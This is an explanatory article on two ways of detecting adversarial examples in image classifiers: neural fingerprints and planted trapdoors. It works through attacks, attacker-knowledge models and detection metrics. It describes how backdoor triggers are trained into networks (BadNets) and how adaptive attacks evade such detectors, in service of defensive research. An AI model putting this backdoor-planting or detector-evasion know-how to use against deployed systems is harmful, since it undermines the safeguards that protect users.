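# Detecting adversarial examples with embedded reference inputs: fingerprints, trapdoors and what the attacker knows

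## Adversarial examples, detectors and what an attacker may know

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately changed so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. The standard case is an altered photograph that looks like the original to a person but that the classifier puts in a different class. In 2013, two research groups independently showed how to compute such inputs for neural networks, and researchers have looked for defences ever since.

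Some defences try to detect that an image has been altered rather than classify it correctly, and two of them build the detector into the classifier itself. Dathathri, Zheng and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples using Neural Fingerprinting*, train a network to respond in a prescribed way to certain small changes to its input, called fingerprints, and distrust any input around which the response is different. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, plant a weakness, called a trapdoor, that attacks tend to find, and flag inputs that exploit it. Both designs rely on reference inputs that the defender chooses, so how well they work may depend on whether the attacker knows those references or can work them out.

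### Classifiers and small changes

An image classifier takes a list of pixel values, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and returns one of a fixed set of classes. Near its end, a neural network classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and it returns the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The decision boundary between two classes is the set of inputs for which their logits are tied for the largest. An attack searches for a small change that moves an input across this boundary.

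An attacker who could change anything could swap the whole picture, so researchers limit the size of the change to a perturbation budget, written ε. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as a changed input x′ that the classifier gets wrong and whose distance from the natural input x is at most ε. The two most common distances are L-infinity and L2. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

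A toy example shows why small changes are enough. Suppose a classifier separates sevens from ones in images of 100 pixels, and the gap between its two logits (seven minus one) is a weighted sum of the pixels, with every weight either +1 or −1. For one image the gap is 2, which softmax turns into a probability of 88 per cent for "seven". An attacker then changes every pixel by 0.03, down where the weight is +1 and up where it is −1. Each change lowers the gap by 0.03, so all 100 together lower it by 3, to −1, and the image is classified as a one with a probability of 73 per cent. The L-infinity size of this change is 0.03 and its L2 size is √(100 × 0.03²) = 0.3. A change of the same L2 size to a single pixel would move the gap by only 0.3, and the image would still be classified as a seven.

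Real images have many more numbers that can be changed slightly. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph of a robin that a standard network recognises with 98.23 per cent confidence. After changes of at most 4/255 per pixel, about 0.016, the network gets it wrong. The experiments on detectors repeatedly use two collections of smaller images: MNIST, which has 70,000 greyscale pictures of handwritten digits at 28 × 28 pixels, and CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 colour pictures of objects such as trucks and aeroplanes at 32 × 32.

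Perturbation budgets vary widely between experiments. For several of their attacks, Dathathri and colleagues allow an L-infinity change of 0.4 on MNIST, which a person would notice, and 0.05 on CIFAR-10. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) mostly uses 0.031 on CIFAR-10, or 8 brightness levels out of 256. L2 figures are even harder to compare, because Athalye and colleagues normalise theirs by the number of pixels, which makes them much smaller than the plain distance.

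Carlini and colleagues concede that none of these budgets describes a real attacker very well. They argue for using them anyway because a defence that fails against small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted ones too.

### The standard attacks

Random testing is a poor way to find adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing a failure that occurs once in a billion trials. Attacks search for them instead, and most follow the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would alter the loss, a measure of the classifier's error.

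The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) takes a single step, moving every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL). The toy attack on the seven used FGSM. The Basic Iterative Method (BIM) takes many smaller steps of this kind. Dathathri and colleagues run it in two variants, BIM-a, which stops as soon as the classifier errs, and BIM-b, which always takes 50 steps. Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) also iterates, typically starting from a random point near the original, and brings the result back inside the budget after each step. The Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA), which is less common, alters a few influential pixels at a time.

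The Carlini-Wagner attack usually looks for the smallest change that works, rather than staying within a fixed budget. It minimises ‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′), where ℓ falls as the logit of the attacker's chosen class overtakes all the others. The attacker searches over c to balance the two terms. The attacker can also require the chosen class's logit to exceed the others by a set margin, which yields "high-confidence" adversarial examples.

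Simultaneous Perturbation Stochastic Approximation (SPSA) does not need the model's gradients. It takes small random steps, measures how the output changes, and uses those changes to estimate which direction to move in. This helps against gradient masking, a fault in which a defence scrambles the gradients and so stops attacks that follow them, even though adversarial examples still exist.

An attack is targeted if the attacker chooses in advance which wrong class the classifier should output, and untargeted if any error will do. The attacker can also add a term to the quantity the attack minimises that measures how strongly the detector flags the input. This gives an adaptive attack, which tries to fool the classifier and detector together. An attacker who lacks the weights, the numbers a network learns in training, can train a surrogate model and attack that instead, since adversarial examples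 for one network often fool another.

### Detecting and abstaining

Carlini and Wagner (2017), who examined ten detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, observed that researchers had turned to rejecting adversarial examples because no defence had yet managed to classify them correctly. Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data, has held up better than most remedies, but it lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a trade-off between robustness and accuracy as inherent, and Dathathri and colleagues add that robust classifiers need more training data. The hope is that a detector can leave ordinary inputs alone and abstain on suspicious ones.

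Abstaining helps only if a person or another system can make the decision instead. NIST describes a commercial phishing-page detector that passes its uncertain cases to human analysts. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 of these cases. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking and blurring images, without using gradients.

Detecting an attack is closer in difficulty to classifying the attacked input correctly than many researchers have assumed. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves that, ignoring the computation required, detecting attacks with perturbations up to a given size is equivalent to classifying correctly under perturbations up to half that size.

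A detector reduces each input to a score and compares the score with a threshold. For fingerprints, the score measures how far the network's responses differ from the prescribed ones. For trapdoors, it measures how closely the network's internal activity resembles the activity the trapdoor produces. The true-positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs that it flags by mistake. A stricter threshold raises both rates.

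A detector's true-positive rate and false-positive rate need to be read together. Suppose a detector with a true-positive rate of 94 per cent and a false-positive rate of 5 per cent receives 10,000 ordinary images and 100 adversarial ones. It catches 94 attacks and raises 500 false alarms. Carlini and Wagner tested two detectors that caught 70 per cent of attacks on CIFAR-10 only at a false-positive rate of 40 per cent, and they considered that enough to count both detectors as failures.

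The AUC (area under the curve) summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the probability that the detector ranks a random adversarial input as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Papers often print it as a percentage. A detector with a high AUC can still perform badly at low false-positive rates. If it ranks 1 per cent of ordinary images as more suspicious than every adversarial example, and the other 99 per cent as less suspicious, its AUC is 0.99, but it catches nothing at any false-positive rate below 1 per cent.

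Dathathri and colleagues report AUC for fingerprinting. Shan and colleagues instead set a threshold from a tolerable false-positive rate and report the share of attacks caught, so the two sets of results cannot be compared directly. Both measures are averages over the adversarial examples the experimenters made. Athalye and colleagues stress that an attacker needs only one method that works, so the defender has to show that none does.

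### What the attacker knows

A detection rate therefore has to come with a description of the attacker. The table sorts three kinds of attacker by the six pieces of knowledge that matter for detectors with embedded references.

| What the attacker knows | Static attacker | Partially informed attacker | Fully informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Usually | Usually; if not, uses a surrogate model | Yes |
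| Training data | Varies | Varies | Varies; yes in the white-box definition of NIST |
| That a detector exists | No | Yes | Yes |
| The detector's rule | No | Usually, at least in outline | Yes |
| Distribution of the references | No | Often | Yes |
| Exact references | No | No | Yes |
| Name in Carlini and Wagner | Zero-knowledge | Limited-knowledge | Perfect-knowledge |
| Name in Shan and colleagues | Static | Skilled | Oracle |

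A static attacker attacks the classifier as if it had no defence. A defence that fails against this attacker is ineffective, but Carlini and colleagues regard success as the bare minimum and no evidence that the defence will hold against anyone better informed. Carlini and Wagner apply the same logic to partially informed attackers. If a static attack succeeds, there is no need to try a partially informed one, and if a fully informed attacker fails, those who know less will fail too. Tests with partially informed attackers are useful when the static attack fails and the fully informed one succeeds, because the defence then depends on keeping its secret.

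The more common labels, white-box, grey-box and black-box, do not correspond reliably to these columns. NIST uses "white-box" for an attacker who knows everything about the system, including the training data, and "grey-box" for anything between that and almost no knowledge. Guo and colleagues' example of a grey-box attacker knows the network's architecture but not its weights. Shan and colleagues call their starting point "basic white box", although their attacker has neither the training data nor the detector. Athalye and colleagues use "white-box" for an attacker who knows the classifier, the defence and the distribution of the random numbers that the defence draws at test time, but not the numbers themselves. They attack such defences with Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random draws and so does not require knowing the actual draw.

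*Detecting Adversarial Examples via Neural Fingerprinting*, by Dathathri, Zheng and colleagues, uses four names for an attacker who has the weights but not the fingerprints. An early version, from March 2018, calls this attacker "blackbox". The 2019 version uses "grey-box" in the running text, "partial-white-box" above one table and "whitebox" above another. The results did not change with the names. All three tables across the two versions report an AUC of 98.87 per cent against the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10. The paper also describes *defences* as blackbox or whitebox, depending on whether the defender knows what attack to expect.

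A more consequential problem is that "grey-box" describes what the attacker knows, which may be more than the attack uses. By the 2019 definition, a grey-box attacker knows the distribution from which the defender drew the fingerprints. But the attacks behind the 98.87 per cent figure are standard ones, run against the classifier without any attempt to evade the detector, so in the table's terms the attacker is static. The same authors also ran an EOT attack that samples fingerprints from the known distribution, so that attacker is partially informed. Both experiments are labelled "grey-box", so the label alone doesn't show what each attack used.

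### Fingerprints as a key

Dathathri and colleagues defend their focus on the grey-box attacker by appealing to cryptography. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. The modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public. The opposite approach, security through obscurity, protects a system only until somebody finds out how it works. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the owner of a fingerprinted classifier may publish the method, the weights and the distribution of the fingerprints, but must keep the exact sequence of random fingerprints secret because it is the key.

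Carlini and colleagues accept that a defence may keep a small secret if the defender can replace it efficiently after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Generating new randomness for each input meets these conditions, but adding a fixed random vector to the network's output does not, because an attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

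Fingerprints fall between these cases. The owner can draw new ones instantly, but the network has been trained to respond to the old ones, so a leak means training it again. Shan and colleagues likewise say that the owner can reset a compromised trapdoor, though a new trapdoor also has to be added through training. The second condition is harder to judge. A cipher's published algorithm contains no trace of the key, but training leaves a trace of the fingerprints in the network's weights, which the grey-box attacker has.

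Whether the fingerprints stay secret also depends on where the classifier runs. In the 2018 version, Dathathri and colleagues grant that if the model runs on a device the attacker holds, we should assume the attacker can read the fingerprints from memory. They rely on secrecy when the model runs in the cloud. But an attacker who copied the weights from the cloud server might well find the fingerprints stored beside them. The grey-box attacker is most plausible when the weights come from a source other than that server, for instance because the owner has published the classifier and runs only the detector in private.

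## How fingerprint detection works

Neural fingerprinting trains a classifier both to put each image in the right class and to respond in prescribed ways to small changes the defender makes to the image. At test time, the detector makes the same changes to the incoming image and checks whether the network responds as prescribed. Zheng (2018), one of the method's two lead authors, calls this a "local consistency check" in the talk *Towards Robust Deep Learning*.

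### The fingerprints and the training loss

Before training, the defender draws N input perturbations, Δx₁ to Δx_N, each with the same dimensions as an image. They stay fixed from then on, and all classes share them. For each perturbation i and each class j, the defender also chooses an output change Δyᵢⱼ, which is a list of K numbers, one per class. A fingerprint is a pair (Δxᵢ, Δyᵢⱼ), so N perturbations and K classes give N × K fingerprints. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, Dathathri and colleagues mostly used 30 perturbations, giving 300 fingerprints.

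The prescribed changes apply to the normalised logits. If h(x) is the list of logits for an image x, and ‖h(x)‖ is the L2 length of that list, then

φ(x) = h(x) / ‖h(x)‖

is the list of normalised logits, which always has length 1. The network's response to perturbation i is

F(x, Δxᵢ) = φ(x + Δxᵢ) − φ(x).

Without the normalisation, training could satisfy the fingerprints just by scaling up the logits. Suppose that adding Δx₁ shifts the raw logits by 0.001 in the prescribed direction. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by 1,000 turns this into a shift of 1. But this scales all the logits equally, so the ranking of the classes stays the same for every image, and the network is no more sensitive to Δx₁ relative to the size of its logits. Dividing the logit vector by its length cancels any such scaling.

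The fingerprint loss measures how far the responses are from the prescribed ones:

L_fp(x, k) = Σᵢ ‖F(x, Δxᵢ) − Δyᵢₖ‖².

Here k is the true class of x, and the sum runs over all N perturbations. The loss for x does not use the fingerprints of other classes. Training minimises the sum of L₀ + α · L_fp over the training images, where L₀ is the ordinary classification loss. Dathathri and colleagues present the method with α = 1 but in practice choose α to balance the two losses. Their 2018 version divides the fingerprint loss by N, which only changes the scale of α.

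Neither loss involves adversarial examples, so the defender can train the network without guessing which attack to expect.

### The test and its cost

Nobody has told the detector the true class of an incoming image, so it has to compare the responses with the fingerprints of every class. For each class j it computes the average mismatch

D_j(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖F(x, Δxᵢ) − Δyᵢⱼ‖,

and it accepts the image if D_j(x) is at most a threshold τ for at least one class. A lower τ is stricter.

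A small made-up example has three classes (cat, dog and ship) and two perturbations. For both perturbations, the defender wants the normalised logit of the true class to fall by 0.5 and the other two to rise by 0.6. The threshold is 0.3. The table shows the outputs for a real photograph of a cat and an altered one that the model classifies as a dog.

| Input | Normalised logits (cat, dog, ship) | Change |
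|---|---|---|
| Real cat | (1.00, 0.00, 0.00) | |
| Real cat + Δx₁ | (0.48, 0.60, 0.64) | (−0.52, +0.60, +0.64) |
| Real cat + Δx₂ | (0.60, 0.48, 0.64) | (−0.40, +0.48, +0.64) |
| Altered cat | (0.60, 0.80, 0.00) | |
| Altered cat + Δx₁ | (0.48, 0.80, 0.36) | (−0.12, 0.00, +0.36) |
| Altered cat + Δx₂ | (0.28, 0.96, 0.00) | (−0.32, +0.16, 0.00) |

The prescribed change for a cat is (−0.5, +0.6, +0.6). The real photograph's first response differs from it by (−0.02, 0, +0.04), which has length 0.04. The second differs by (+0.10, −0.12, +0.04), which has length 0.16. The average mismatch is 0.10, below the threshold, so the detector accepts the image. The same responses have average mismatches of 1.49 and 1.56 with the fingerprints for dog and ship.

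The altered photograph has average mismatches of 0.76 for cat, 1.10 for dog and 1.20 for ship. None is below the threshold of 0.3, so the detector rejects the image. If the threshold were 0.8, the detector would accept it, because the rule in the paper accepts a match with any class. The image would match the fingerprints for *cat*, but the user would receive the answer "dog". A stricter detector could check only the fingerprints of the class that the classifier returned.

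Dathathri and colleagues say the test takes O(NK) forward passes, meaning that the number of times the network has to run grows in proportion to N × K. But N + 1 passes are enough, one for the image itself and one for each perturbed copy, because all classes share the perturbations. The detector then makes N × K comparisons between short lists of numbers, which take hardly any time. On CIFAR-10 it therefore needs 31 passes where a plain classifier needs one, and it can run them together as a batch. Training also takes more computation, because the loss for each image includes its 30 perturbed copies.

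### Choosing the perturbations and responses

For linear classifiers, Dathathri and colleagues prove a theorem about which perturbations to use. They have no such result for deep networks, so they draw each pixel of each Δxᵢ uniformly at random between −ε and ε. Random perturbations also have little structure for an attacker to exploit.

The defender must choose N and ε. The usual setting on CIFAR-10 was N = 30 and ε = 0.003, while one set of MNIST experiments used N = 10 and ε = 0.03. For their main results, the authors searched over a grid of values and reported the best detection score, so this choice drew on known attacks even though the training did not. More perturbations generally improved detection. A larger ε made the Carlini-Wagner attack somewhat harder to detect, and the authors suggest this is because it makes smaller changes than the other attacks.

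In the 2019 version, Dathathri and colleagues specify output changes of −0.75 for the true class and +0.25 for each of the others, whichever perturbation the detector adds. They say the method is not sensitive to these values. In the 2018 version, they specify nearly the opposite, +0.7 for the true class and −0.235 for the others. Yet both versions report identical detection scores for the standard attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so one of the descriptions probably does not match the tested networks.

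With either choice, an attacker who has read the paper knows every Δy, and only the Δx are secret. So Dathathri and colleagues also tried random output changes. In 2018 they flipped the sign of the whole prescription with probability one half, separately for each perturbation. In 2019 they drew every entry of every Δyᵢⱼ uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5. With 30 perturbations and ten classes, this adds 3,000 random numbers to the secret. They used this version against attackers who know the distribution of the fingerprints and try to exploit it.

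The research code for *Neural Fingerprinting* (Dathathri, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) stores the fingerprints in the same log directory as the trained weights, so anyone who copied that directory would have both.

### How steep the network has to be

Dathathri and colleagues do not work out how sharply a network must respond to match these fingerprints, but the answer follows from their settings. A number drawn uniformly between −ε and ε has a mean square of ε²/3. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values, so the typical L2 length of a perturbation is

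0.003 × √(3072/3) = 0.003 × 32 ≈ 0.1.

The prescribed output change has length

√(0.75² + 9 × 0.25²) ≈ 1.06.

Two lists of length 1 can be at most 2 apart, so an output change of 1.06 is more than half the largest possible change. Dividing 1.06 by the unrounded length of the input change, 0.096, gives about 11, so the output has to move about 11 times as far as the input along each of the 30 chosen directions.

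This assumes that pixel values run from 0 to 1, the scale used for the paper's attack budgets. One brightness level in an ordinary image file is then 1/255, or about 0.004. The perturbations are smaller than that, so such a file could not store them, and the detector has to add them after loading the image.

The paper describes ε as the end of a uniform range, but the instructions for the research code describe it as a standard deviation. If the instructions are right, the perturbations are √3 times as long and the ratio is about 6. The 2018 prescription has a length of 0.99 instead of 1.06, which barely changes the ratio. On MNIST, with ε = 0.03 and 784 pixels, the perturbations have a typical length of 0.49 and the ratio is only about 2, so the extreme steepness is specific to the CIFAR-10 setting.

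A network that matched the fingerprint exactly would misclassify the perturbed copies. Both φ(x) and φ(x + Δxᵢ) have length 1. With a prescription of −0.75 for the true class and +0.25 for the others, an exact match is therefore possible only if the true class's normalised logit starts at most about 0.90 above the average of the other nine. The prescribed change reduces that lead by 1, which puts the true class below the average of the others. A mismatch of about 0.1 is enough to avoid this, so a trained network need not behave this way. But the fingerprint loss pushes it towards classifying a photograph correctly and 30 visually indistinguishable copies incorrectly. The ordinary classification loss does not counteract this, because it covers only the original photograph.

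Random signs make it impossible for the network to match all the prescribed responses exactly. If φ(x) + Δy and Δy both have length 1, then φ(x) − Δy has length √3, but normalised logits always have length 1. With half the signs each way, the average mismatch cannot fall below about 0.37, even on a perfect training image. Detection can still work if adversarial examples have a larger mismatch, but the defender has to set the threshold above this minimum.

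Robust training usually pushes a network in the opposite direction. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, add random noise to a copy of each training image and penalise the network for any difference between its outputs on the original and the noisy copy. They aim to flatten the output around natural images, so that compressing, resizing or cropping a photograph does not change the result. If the defender set every Δy to zero, the fingerprint loss would be almost the same penalty. The main difference would be that stability training draws new noise at every step, whereas fingerprinting reuses the same N perturbations. Zheng's doctoral thesis, *Exploiting Structure for Scalable and Robust Deep Learning* (2018), presents the two methods side by side.

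In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) train a network to be smooth by penalising it whenever random noise moves its output by more than a chosen multiple of the noise's length. After this training, the output on CIFAR-10 moved on average 0.081 times as far as the input. Setting the limit at about 0.7 or higher had almost no effect, because ordinary training already kept the network below it. The ratio of 11 for fingerprints is far larger than 0.081. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Khan and colleagues measure an internal layer of 64 numbers and rescale the colour channels first, but these differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

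A fingerprinted network does not have to be steep in every direction. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so noise that the defender did not choose will usually have little in common with any of the 30 perturbations, and the fingerprint loss does not directly constrain how the network responds to it. Harmless edits could still cause false alarms. Saving a photograph as a JPEG can easily change pixels by a whole brightness level or more, and the detector would have to find the prescribed responses around the compressed copy as well to avoid flagging it.

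### Accuracy on ordinary images

Steepness on this scale did not damage the classifier's performance on the original test images. Networks trained with fingerprints reached 85 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, plus or minus one point, and about 99 per cent on MNIST, which Dathathri and colleagues described in 2018 as similar to the accuracy of the same models trained without fingerprints. A network with enough capacity can apparently learn both tasks, at least if it is fairly small and has a modest accuracy to preserve.

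These figures count the classifier's answers before the detector rejects anything, so they leave out the cost of false positives.

All of the protection comes from the detector's test, because fingerprinting does not make the classifier itself hard to fool. With the detector switched off, BIM and the Carlini-Wagner attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero on both datasets.

### An experiment with two clusters

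The test works only if the responses match the fingerprints around real images and fail to match them around adversarial ones. Training directly encourages only the match around real images. The loss has no term that penalises a good match where there are no data, so a mismatch there has to arise as a side effect of training.

Dathathri and colleagues looked for this side effect in two dimensions, where they could plot the fingerprint loss at every point. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units each to separate points drawn from two Gaussian clusters. The network learned an almost straight boundary without fingerprints and a more curved one with them. In the fingerprinted network, the fingerprint loss was low in pockets around the two clusters and higher elsewhere, so a detector with a suitable threshold would accept points inside the pockets and reject the rest. Zheng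 shows the loss for networks trained with and without fingerprints, and attributes the tight fit around the data to the fingerprint training.

The experiment supports the idea behind the method, but its two-dimensional setting is very favourable. A few perturbations can cover every direction in a plane, whereas 30 perturbations span less than 1 per cent of the dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. Nobody can inspect the loss everywhere in a space that large. The responses may also happen to match in regions outside the pockets, and an attacker needs to find only one such region within the perturbation budget.

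## How trapdoor detection works

A trapdoor detector rejects any input that carries a mark of where attacks are likely to end up, whereas a fingerprint detector rejects any input that lacks the mark of real data. A fingerprint detector may therefore reject a legitimate but unusual image, because training never shaped the network's responses around images of that kind. A trapdoor detector accepts unfamiliar inputs by default, including adversarial examples that exploit a weakness other than the planted one.

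Shan and colleagues describe their trapdoors as honeypots, the security term for decoys that are deliberately easy to attack. They plant the trapdoors using the backdoor technique, which began as an attack.

### Backdoors

A backdoored network behaves normally until its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, imagined a customer who pays someone else to train a network and then checks its accuracy on images the trainer has never seen. A malicious trainer can pass this check and still control the network by copying some of the training images, adding the trigger to the copies, labeling them with the class the trigger should produce, and training on the copies and the originals together. The network learns the ordinary task from the originals, and it learns from the copies to predict the chosen class when the trigger is present.

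In one experiment the trigger was a small "x" in the corner of a handwritten digit. In another, a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign made the network classify it as a speed-limit sign. Accuracy on clean images of road signs fell by less than 1 per cent. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, gives the example of a face-recognition model that identifies anybody as Bill Gates if a certain symbol is in the picture.

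Gu and colleagues explain why this is possible by imagining two networks, one that classifies the image and one that looks for the trigger, with a final layer that lets the second overrule the first. The customer has fixed the network's size and layout, so the trainer has to fit both jobs into the same weights by training on the altered copies. A backdoored network can thus reach the same answer by two internal routes, one for ordinary images of a class and one for images with the trigger, and trapdoor detection depends on telling these routes apart.

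### Why an attack should fall in

In a trapdoored network, the owner plants the backdoor and keeps the trigger secret. The owner hopes that an attacker's search for an adversarial example will lead to the trigger, even though the attacker is not looking for it.

Suppose an attacker wants a photograph of a cat classified as a dog. The attack changes the pixels step by step to reduce the loss for "dog", which falls as the network gives "dog" a higher probability. In an ordinary network, the attack finds a natural weak spot, where a small change to the image is enough. In a trapdoored network, adding the dog trapdoor to any image also makes the loss for "dog" very low. Shan and colleagues picture this as a large new dip in the loss, close to every image, that the attack slides into before it reaches a natural weak spot.

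Training specifies how the network should classify the original image and the image with the full pattern, but not the images in between, so it does not guarantee a slope that leads into the dip. A network that responded to the pattern only when it was almost complete would satisfy the training objective but give a gradient-following attack no slope to follow. Shan and colleagues prove two theorems about attacks that resemble the trapdoor inside the network, but they acknowledge that these do not show that an attack will always move toward the trapdoor, which has to be tested by experiment.

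### Planting the trapdoor

A trapdoor consists of a pattern δ, a mask that says which pixels it affects, and a mask ratio κ that says how strongly. For each pixel inside the mask, the owner replaces the original value x with

x′ = (1 − κ) · x + κ · δ,

and leaves the other pixels alone. The usual mask ratio was 0.1. A pixel with brightness 100 under a pattern value of 200 becomes 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 200 = 110, so the pattern is faint. To protect a single class, Shan and colleagues used a square of 6 × 6 pixels in the bottom right corner, filled with random noise.

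The tested attacks could not always copy this pattern exactly. At a mask ratio of 0.1, the pattern can shift a pixel by as much as 25 brightness levels out of 255, while the PGD attack could shift each pixel by at most 8. But the attack can also change pixels outside the square, and it only has to produce an effect inside the network similar to the pattern's.

The form of the trapdoor has to suit the attacker's search. *Trap-MID* (Liu and Chen, 2024) adapted trapdoors to model inversion, in which an attacker uses a face-recognition model to reconstruct what the people in its training data look like. The original trapdoors did not work there because the attacker has no perturbation budget and searches for realistic faces, so Liu and Chen had to train their patterns to look natural. *Training with Honeypots* (2026) applies the honeypot idea to language models.

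The owner then trains the network to minimise

ℓ(y, F(x)) + λ · ℓ(yₜ, F(x + Δ)).

Here F is the network, ℓ is the classification loss, y is the true class of the image x, yₜ is the protected class and x + Δ is the image with the trapdoor blended in. The first term trains the network to classify ordinary images correctly. The second trains it to put images of other classes into the protected class when they contain the trapdoor, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

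The network needs enough patterned images to learn the rule. On a dataset of German road signs, detection failed with fewer than about 3 patterned images per 100 clean ones. Shan and colleagues are inconsistent about the ratio they used. Their text gives 0.1 for most datasets and 0.01 for faces, but a table of settings for the version that protects every class gives 0.5 throughout.

Anyone who knows a trapdoor's pattern can add it to any image and fool the classifier, and the detector is the only defence. This weakness may persist even after the network is retrained for another task. When Gu and colleagues retrained a backdoored classifier of American road signs to recognise Swedish ones, the trigger still lowered its accuracy by 25 per cent on average. A trapdoored network passed on without its detector may therefore give its new users a working backdoor.

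### The signature and the threshold

After training, the owner adds the trapdoor to many images from other classes, runs them through the network and records the activations, which are the outputs of its internal neurons. By default Shan and colleagues use the layer just before the softmax output layer, which has 512 neurons in their models for digits and road signs. If g(x) is the list of activations for an image x, the signature is the average

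S = E[g(x + Δ)].

To test an incoming image, the detector compares its activations with the signature by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator is the product of the two L2 lengths. The result is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if they are perpendicular.

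Take a made-up layer with three neurons. Two patterned images produce the activations (5, 0, 2) and (3, 0, 4), so the signature is their average, (4, 0, 3), which has length 5. The threshold is 0.9. A real photograph of a dog produces (1, 2, 2), which has length 3. Its similarity to the signature is

(4 × 1 + 0 × 2 + 3 × 2) / (5 × 3) = 10/15 ≈ 0.67,

and the detector accepts it. An altered photograph of a cat, which the network also classifies as a dog, produces (8, 1, 4), which has length 9. Its similarity is

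(4 × 8 + 0 × 1 + 3 × 4) / (5 × 9) = 44/45 ≈ 0.98,

and the detector flags it. The altered photograph's activations are nearly twice as strong as the signature's, but cosine similarity ignores the difference in length.

The owner sets the threshold according to the false-positive rate they are willing to accept. For a rate of 5 per cent, they compute how similar 1,000 ordinary images are to the signature and set the threshold so that 50 of the images score above it. Using only images of dogs to set the threshold for the "dog" signature keeps the detector from rejecting too many ordinary dog images. An ordinary image of a dog also activates neurons that lead to the answer "dog", so it will probably resemble that signature more than an image of a ship does. If the owner instead used 100 images from each of ten classes, all 50 false alarms could be images of dogs, and the detector would reject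 half of the dog images.

### Protecting every class

A trapdoor for "dog" doesn't protect against an attack that makes the network classify a cat as a ship. To cover every class, the owner plants a separate trapdoor for each one and adds a loss term for each trapdoor to the training objective. The detector compares an input's activations with the signature of the class the network returned. This avoids the loophole in the fingerprint test, where a match with any class is enough.

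The trapdoors have to be distinct enough to leave different signatures. Shan and colleagues built each one from five squares of 3 × 3 pixels, scattered at random over the image and filled with separately drawn noise. For the much larger images in a collection of faces from YouTube videos, they used squares of 21 × 21 pixels and, according to their table of settings, a mask ratio of 0.2. That network had to distinguish 1,283 people and had one trapdoor for each. Even so, each trapdoor sent at least 97 per cent of test images carrying its pattern to the intended class.

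All these trapdoors had a small effect on accuracy:

| Task | Classes | Accuracy without trapdoors | Accuracy with a trapdoor for every class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 10 | 99.2% | 98.6% |
| German road signs | 43 | 97.3% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-10 objects | 10 | 87.3% | 86.9% |
| YouTube faces | 1,283 | 99.4% | 98.8% |

Shan and colleagues report a largest accuracy loss of 1.04 percentage points and think better-designed trapdoors could reduce it. They say the loss is small because many networks leave a large share of their neurons unused. The loss looks bigger when measured in errors, which doubled for the face-recognition model from 6 to 12 per 1,000 images.

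Training took up to 50 per cent longer, measured in passes through the training data. The road-sign and face models needed 30 passes instead of 20, while the other two needed no extra passes. This excludes any extra time the added patterned images take within each pass.

When one network has many trapdoors, some may interfere with each other and attract attacks less effectively. Shan and colleagues suggest finding and replacing the conflicting patterns, but they did not try this.

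### Two additions against informed attackers

An attacker who has the weights and knows the pattern can compute the signature the same way the owner did. Without knowing the pattern, the attacker may still be able to estimate the signature by averaging the activations of adversarial examples made from many different images. If the trapdoor works, these activations are similar, and their average should be close to the signature. A trapdoor that attracts attacks more strongly is therefore also easier to find.

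Nicholas Carlini, who co-invented the Carlini-Wagner attack, used both routes in attacks he developed after a conference accepted the trapdoor paper. Each attack searches for an image that the network misclassifies and whose activations are as far as possible from the signature. Shan and colleagues used these attacks to test two additions to the defence.

The first is to compare only a random subset of neurons. Shan and colleagues found that the signature does not depend on any particular layer. In the road-sign model, about 900 neurons drawn at random from any layers after the first two were enough to recognise ordinary attacks. The owner can therefore keep changing the subset while the classifier is running, with almost no overhead, to deny the attacker a fixed target.

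In the three-neuron example, suppose an attacker who knows the signature (4, 0, 3) finds an altered image with activations (3, 4, 3). The similarity is 0.72, below the threshold of 0.9, mostly because the attacker has raised the second neuron's activation. If the detector uses only the first and third neurons, it compares (3, 3) with (4, 3), gets 0.99 and flags the image. If it uses the first and second, it gets 0.60 and accepts the image. The attacker therefore has to keep the similarity low for most of the subsets the detector might draw.

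The owner draws the subset after training, so the weights contain no trace of it. Unlike a trapdoor, the subset is a key that the owner can replace without more training.

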